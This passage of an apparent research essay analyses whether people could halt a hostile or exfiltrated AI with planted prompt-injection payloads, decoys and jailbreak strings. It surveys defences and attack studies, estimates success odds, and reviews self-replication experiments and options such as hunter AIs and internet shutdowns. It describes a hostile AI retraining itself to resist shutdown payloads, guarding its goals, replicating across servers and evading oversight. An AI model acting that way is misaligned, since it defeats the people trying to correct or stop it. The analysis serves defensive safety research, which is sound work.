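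Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) on models that classify text, for example as spam. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

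The training can take little compute. On the spam task, training with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining cut the success rate of an attack of a given strength from 50% to under 10%. These models were small and chose between only two answers, so an agent would probably need a larger share.

The protection doesn't extend to every new attack. Howe and colleagues trained the models with the hostile string at the end of the text. Larger models also learned to resist a string placed nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted one at the beginning. Training on a fixed list of known attacks is weaker still. MetaSecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist planted instructions, followed only 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* adapted its attack to the model and succeeded 96% of the time. The defended Go programs also beat old adversaries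 but lost to new ones.

### Changing its own weights

Frequent private changes to the AI's weights would hinder people who rely on a retained copy or on earlier queries. For a retained copy, how much the AI has changed in total matters more than how often it changes. In the earlier tests, light fine-tuning stopped many payloads, but most of those made with the best method still worked. Frequency matters more against query attacks, because each change can make earlier answers out of date. Neither large nor frequent changes are likely to do much against readable sentences that already work on models from several developers.

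The AI would need computing power to train each version, test it and send it to its copies. Any copy that missed an update would keep the old weaknesses. Every update could also damage a skill the AI needs.

#### Whether it could keep its goals

An AI that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid changing that goal. If retraining gave its successor a different goal, the successor would use the AI's computers and money for that instead. Training often has unintended effects. In the fine-tuning experiments, for instance, training on programming and mathematics also changed which jailbreaks worked.

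A hostile AI that retrained itself would find it hard to check its successor's goals. It would have to judge them mainly from the successor's behaviour in tests, which can miss hidden dispositions like those in "Sleeper Agents". The AI's developer faced much the same problem when training it and failed to solve it.

How much this would deter the AI depends on how much retraining it needs. If hidden dispositions can survive further training, the AI might reasonably expect its goals to survive a small amount, such as training against one known payload. It could also retrain a single copy and watch it for a while before replacing the others. Heavy retraining would be riskier, but it protected models best in the preset-answer tests.

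Fear of losing its goals would therefore probably discourage an AI from making the changes that would protect it most, but not from repairing weaknesses one at a time. It wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care what its successors wanted. People running a stolen model might not care either, as long as it still did its work.

### How attackers have beaten published defences

Strong evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage when they can study a defence and keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences, including filters, special prompts and extra training. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

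The attackers had generous access. One method trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write payloads. For each test case, it ran 32 separate sessions of five attempts, received the target's output after every attempt, and used the scores to update that model. For some defences, the score included the probability that the target assigned to the attacker's chosen words. The search on AgentDojo needed less access. Excluding scenarios in which it never succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. At one usable encounter an hour, that would take between 13 hours and about four and a half days, far less time than the 10,000 queries in the earlier example would take. But the search also required observing how the agent responded each time.

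People did better than the search. More than 500 joined a competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Most individual attempts still failed. Against GPT-5 with medium reasoning and MELON, 1.1% of submissions worked. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 63 of them for an even chance of at least one success. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants did not run out of ideas. They could see the agent's whole conversation before writing the payload,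 which people facing a hostile AI could rarely do.

#### Who would move second

The title *The Attacker Moves Second* means that the defender commits to a defence before the attacker studies it and adapts. Humans would be in the attacker's position if they had the hostile AI's weights and harness and the AI had stopped changing. They could then make thousands of attempts in private, and the AI would see only the finished payload.

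People who plant text move first, because they choose the words before the AI arrives. The AI may already know the technique. Tracebit published its context bombs, for example, so an AI that reads the web could learn to recognise them. Human attackers would also, in effect, move first against an AI of unknown origin whose defences they had never seen.

In a conflict, attackers who start with the second move may keep it for only one attempt, because the AI's other copies or its operators may block an attack text once it has worked.

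### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer can make it harder to attack. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computing two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used before answering. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more, even though the researchers had not trained the models against the attacks. In one of these tests, web pages contained planted instructions to output a particular word.

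The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. People needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest level (an average of 22.6) as at the lowest (11.0), and the three middle levels differed little from one another. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

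Reasoning helped most when the rule was clear. It helped little when attackers could rephrase a harmful request so that answering no longer clearly broke a policy. A hostile AI can state a clear rule against obeying orders found in files, so reasoning might help it resist a planted shutdown order. Reasoning may help less with judging whether a password is real, which is less clear-cut.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the idea on 12 open models and found a similar benefit. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The prompt had told the model to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning helped it follow that rule. As in the OpenAI tests, longer reasoning brought no clear gain against directly harmful requests.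 *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so a vulnerable AI can't rely on it to make up for poor training.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite effect when they counted an attack as successful if the unwanted text appeared anywhere in the reasoning. On this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. If each token has at least a small chance p of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least

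1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A bad thought that a hostile AI later rejects does no damage unless the AI runs commands while reasoning, in which case it could matter. It could also matter if the AI's developer can read its reasoning and is trying to find its copies.

Longer reasoning also takes time and computing power, and attackers may be able to cut it short. Zaremba and colleagues tried a prompt meant to make the models think less, and o1-preview resisted it much better than o1-mini. For images, they found that more reasoning made a model more robust, but it did not reliably help against the newer attack by Nie and colleagues.

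### Larger models

Greater size alone does not reliably protect a model. Howe and colleagues compared models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. When the task was judging film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, a model about 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. *JailBound* (2026) found that the models easiest to jailbreak in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were mid-sized.

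Size was more useful in combination with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, although each round used more computing. Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker would have to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spent more on training. For a model of fixed size, they found a relationship of roughly this form:

attack computing ∝ (defence computing)^s, with s below 1

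If s were 0.5, an attacker could match a fourfold increase in the defender's computing power by doubling their own. Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. But as models grew, attacks needed more computing power relative to defence, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continued. A hostile AI running on a few rented machines might have less computing power for training than its opponents had for attacking it.

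### A target more capable than its attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that human attackers would struggle, in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used language models to imitate human jailbreakers, first removing the models' refusals so they would take part, and tested four attack methods across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

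They measured capability by the score s on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap between attacker and target is

gap = ln(s_attacker / (1 − s_attacker)) − ln(s_target / (1 − s_target))

If p is the chance that at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeds, the typical relationship across their targets was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8%. The formula gives that attacker a 31% chance of success against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. If this held for hostile AIs, people without AI help would soon be unlikely to talk a more capable system into anything.

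The forecast is uncertain because Panfilov and colleagues didn't test human attackers, and the formula has to be extended to targets more capable than those in the study. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. The study also covered only attempts to outwit a model with words. An attack doesn't always require greater general ability, since the adversary that beat KataGo played Go at about a novice's level. However, Kurakin and colleagues cite recent work that found gradient-based attacks less effective on larger and newer language models.

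Later tests have found a weaker link between capability and robustness than the jailbreak study did. These tests planted instructions in material the agent was reading, whereas the jailbreaks came from the user. Human attackers would usually have to reach a hostile AI through such material. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest of the 13 models to attack. *INFUSE* concludes from 41,824 attack runs that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model robust.

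People would also have AI tools, so their chances of success may depend on the gap in capability between the hostile AI and the best attacking model they can use. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that attacks written by people in the Dziemian competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, they built an automated attacker made up of teams of AI agents that rewrote payloads, saw one another's best attempts and shared notes.

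The planted text asked for a harmless action unrelated to the agent's task, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutoring session. A model can't resist a harmless request by recognising danger, so these requests test whether it separates its instructions from the text it reads. Human attackers could use a similar request to make a hostile AI contact a server, which would reveal the AI's location. With the strongest attacking models, the method succeeded even against the most robust targets, and every target became easier to attack as the attacking model became more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections that surround Gemini, and an exfiltrated copy would lack them too.

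The agents received a score after each attempt, with partial credit for making the model use the right tool with the wrong details. A hostile AI would not give its opponents such scores, so they would have to run the search on a retained copy or a proxy. Without either, their AI tools would help them much less.

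## Estimating whether an attack would stop the system

To stop one copy of a hostile AI, human attackers have to identify the system well enough to choose a suitable payload. The AI then has to read the payload and do what the attackers intended. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(stop) = P(identification) × P(delivery) × P(compliance)

Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. KILLBENCH measured only compliance, so for now anyone making an estimate has to guess the other terms. Lee and colleagues say the natural next step is to measure the product of delivery and compliance.

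### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers have an 80% chance of identifying the system and a 50% chance of getting it to read the payload. For compliance, take the 39% of runs in which AutoGuard immediately stopped an alignment-stripped agent. The result is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.39 ≈ 0.16

The measured figure is also uncertain. AutoGuard stopped the stripped agent only 6% of the time on the kinds of task that Lee and colleagues had not used to develop it, which would lower the product to about 2%. Counting the runs in which the agent stopped later would raise the product to about 21%.

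The formula assumes that an unsuitable payload never works, which was nearly true of the GCG string and the legal warning against the stripped agent.

Improving the smallest term can increase the result the most. In the example, perfect identification would raise the result only from 16% to 20%, whereas guaranteed delivery would raise it to 31% and guaranteed compliance to 40%.

An average can also hide large differences between systems. Suppose half of all hostile AIs are careless and half are careful. The careless ones read the payload 90% of the time and comply 70% of the time, while the careful ones have rates of 10% and 8%. The averages are still 50% and 39%, which give an estimate of 16% if the chance of identification is 80%. But the attack would stop a careless AI about 50% of the time and a careful one only 0.6% of the time. The careful AI is probably more dangerous, and the 16%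 estimate would badly mislead the people facing it.

### The three cases

The table applies the formula to the cases described earlier. The identification and delivery figures are guesses based on the access people would have in each case. The compliance figure is 39% for every case except the retrained successor, where it is 10%, roughly in line with the best preset-answer payload's results on heavily retrained models (4% and 12%).

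| Case | Identification | Delivery | Compliance | Chance of stopping one copy | Term that limits it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent on its developer's servers | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 37% | Compliance |
| B: exfiltrated model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 7% | Delivery |
| C: retrained successor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4% | Compliance |
| C: unknown origin | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.8% | Identification |

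In case A, the developer knows the model and can put text directly into its context, so the main uncertainty is whether the model would comply. The developer could probably do better than 39% by testing many payloads on its own copy first.

In case B, the 20% guess for delivery applies to people trying to reach an AI running on a rented server. If the AI breaks into a network full of decoys, delivery is close to certain, and the chance of stopping it rises to about 35%. The network's owner may therefore have a reasonable defence against an exfiltrated model that everyone else has little hope of reaching.

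Case C covers two problems. People facing a retrained successor may know which model it came from but have no payload that still works on the successor. If the system's origin is unknown, a suitable payload might exist without anyone knowing to use it. A readable sentence that works on several model families would reduce the need to identify the system, though it might have a lower compliance rate than a payload chosen for the right family.

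### Why ten attempts are not ten separate chances

If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 82% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent. Attackers who misidentify the system will choose the wrong payload every time, and the AI may respond the same way each time it reads the same text. The next table uses the numbers from the worked example.

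| What can change between attempts | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| Identification, delivery and compliance | 82% |
| Delivery and compliance | 71% |
| Delivery only | 31% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for attackers who keep using one payload against one system. In KILLBENCH, Lee and colleagues ran each prompt once, with their agents set to choose words with very little randomness. The 39% is therefore better read as the share of situations in which the payload works than as an independent chance of success each time the same agent reads it.

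In *pwning sonnet with data science*, the blogger technoyoda describes ten runs with the same planted instructions. In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fetched the page once, noticed that it did not contain the expected article, and refused to follow the instructions. The attack would probably have failed on an eleventh run too.

Tracebit's October tests of decoys provide better evidence. With all nine techniques in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, or 19%. But the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of its ten runs, Opus in three and GLM in two, while the other four models failed in all 40 of theirs. If every run had a 19% chance of success, those 40 runs would all fail less than once in 3,000 times.

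Attackers would gain more by trying different kinds of payload than by repeating one. A forged instruction and a worthless file exploit different weaknesses, so one might work on an AI that ignores the other.

### Many copies

Identical copies have the same weights, so they tend to respond alike to the same input. Their responses can still differ because the copies are working on different tasks, have processed different material, or generate some words at random.

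Whether this similarity helps the attackers depends on how many copies they need to stop. Suppose there are 20 copies, each with a 16% chance of stopping. If the copies respond independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one stops, but practically no chance that they all do. If they always respond alike, both chances are 16%. Attackers who want one copy to reveal where the others are would therefore prefer varied copies, while those who want to end the threat need the copies to share a weakness and have to reach every one of them.

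#### How quickly the survivors recover

An attack that misses a few copies may achieve only a pause if the AI can replicate. If a fraction s of the population survives, the number of doublings needed to restore it is

log₂(1/s)

If an attack halted 95% of the AI's copies, one in 20 would remain, and those would have to double about 4.3 times (log₂ 20) to restore the original number. Halting 99% would raise that to 6.6 doublings, only 2.3 more. Halting just 16% would set the AI back by about a quarter of one doubling.

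If each copy made another every hour, the population would recover from a 95% loss in a little over four hours. At one copy a week, recovery would take a month. The attackers could attack again in the meantime, but the survivors may be the copies that the payload doesn't affect. New copies made from them would share that resistance, so the same payload might have little effect the second time.

### How readily AI systems can replicate

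In tests, language models can now copy themselves onto poorly protected computers. Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model and its harness there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6% for the version released in May 2025 to 81% for the one released in February 2026, although these models installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

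The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and the model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

However, a population would not necessarily double every hour. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each server, about one chain in 1,000 would succeed on all three, though a copy that failed could try again.

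The servers were also unusually easy targets, each with one simple security flaw and no other defences. The researchers gave the agents the server's address but left them to find the flaw. Every server also had the graphics processors needed to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

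An AI with money could rent computers instead. Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so running 1,000 copies would cost between $24,000 and $48,000 a day. A more capable model might need much more expensive hardware.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It describes tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at other parts of replication. It judged that the systems of the time could not combine the abilities needed for a loss of control over long periods and in the real world. It made that judgment in February, before agents kept up the intrusion at Hugging Face for more than four days. But those agents were using models on OpenAI's servers and did not have to find their own computers to run on.

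Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflict. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that an AI could replicate. They considered only systems available up to mid-2025, so they missed most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

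Whether an AI replicates depends on whether it tries to, as well as whether it can. Air and colleagues report that success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate. Pressure may make an AI more likely to try. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps cutting back the services an agent is running, to see whether the agent replicates in response. An attack that stopped some of a hostile AI's copies would put the rest under similar pressure.

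### What a brief halt can achieve

A temporary halt may be enough to protect one network. Five minutes into Tracebit's October tests, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary decoys, but in none of the 70 runs with all nine techniques. After two hours, they had reached one in 70 of the runs with ordinary decoys and 13 of the runs with all nine techniques.

When Tracebit gave GLM a series of encrypted files to crack, its average time to a first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31, but it still reached one in all ten runs. The extra 27 minutes might be enough for an automated system to replace stolen passwords. They would have made little difference to OpenAI in July, when staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after an alert.

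A pause could also help a developer regain control of its servers, or give the police time to seize a machine before the AI leaves it. If the AI has copies elsewhere, though, they can continue during the pause. Tracebit notes that an attacker's harness can run several attempts in parallel, so a decoy that delays one agent might not delay the whole operation.

To end the threat from an AI with dispersed copies, people would have to find and remove the halted copies before they could resume running. They would also have to find and remove any copies that were switched off and so couldn't read a payload, and stop anyone from restarting the AI from a stored copy of its weights.

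### Alternatives to an adversarial attack

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He examines specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulse, because the country could conceivably use each quickly and without other governments' help. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be important too.

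#### Specialised AI tools

Vermeer describes two kinds of tool. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the hostile AI's copies and delete them.

The hunters and the vermin would both have to break into computers and survive against a capable opponent. The hunters would have one advantage, because people could give them entire data centres to run on, while the hostile AI would have to steal its computing power. But restrictions that kept the hunters under human control might also make them too weak to win. A kill switch built into the vermin could weaken them too, since the hostile AI might find it and use it.

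Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. They overlap with adversarial attacks because a tool could carry a payload to machines that people can't reach. But a tool with enough control over a machine to delete the AI wouldn't need the payload.

#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet could stop copies of the AI system from spreading and coordinating, but there is no single switch that turns it off. The U.S. government could try to make the largest network companies stop routing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States.

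Another approach would target the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But stored records would keep many names working for about a day after an attack, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

People could also physically disconnect the internet. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

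An internet shutdown would severely damage services that people depend on, and it would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove the AI, without the internet to coordinate and without most of their ways to deliver a payload. Any attack that relied on web pages or email would therefore have to come before the shutdown. Vermeer similarly suggests that a government using both AI tools and an internet shutdown should use the tools first.

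#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a pulse of more than three-quarters of the maximum strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside by a factor of ten, and data centres may have this kind of protection. The pulse could do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a known data centre would be better.

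He doesn't expect any of the three options to be reliable. An adversarial payload would usually do far less damage than an internet shutdown or a pulse, though planted text can also disrupt harmless agents. So it would be reasonable to try a payload with a low chance of success, as long as trying it didn't delay something more likely to work. But a payload has the same main weakness as a shutdown, which is that it can stop the AI's activity for a while without removing the AI.

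### What decision-makers lacked in RAND's exercise

RAND ran its exercise four times in 2025 with current and former officials, RAND staff and outside researchers. The scenario began after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. Participants did not know who was responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

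The participants' lack of information about the attacker affected their military and diplomatic choices as well as their technical response. They wanted to prepare for further military action if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so misidentifying the attacker could lose them China's help when they needed it.

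They also wanted to capture and analyse versions of the AI quickly, but noted that private companies had most of the necessary expertise. The government would have to rely on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. People designing a payload would need the same expertise and information.

In all four runs, participants wanted to counterattack once they knew they were facing an AI, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also lacked a good way to shut down selected machines, such as compromised robots, without shutting down everything. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the communications they would use to organise a response.

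The participants had no detailed plan for any of this. The exercise was a discussion, so it can't show whether the capabilities they asked for would have worked. But a payload would be hard to use in such a crisis unless people had already decided who could authorise it, which networks would carry it and who would shut down the machines while the AI was halted.
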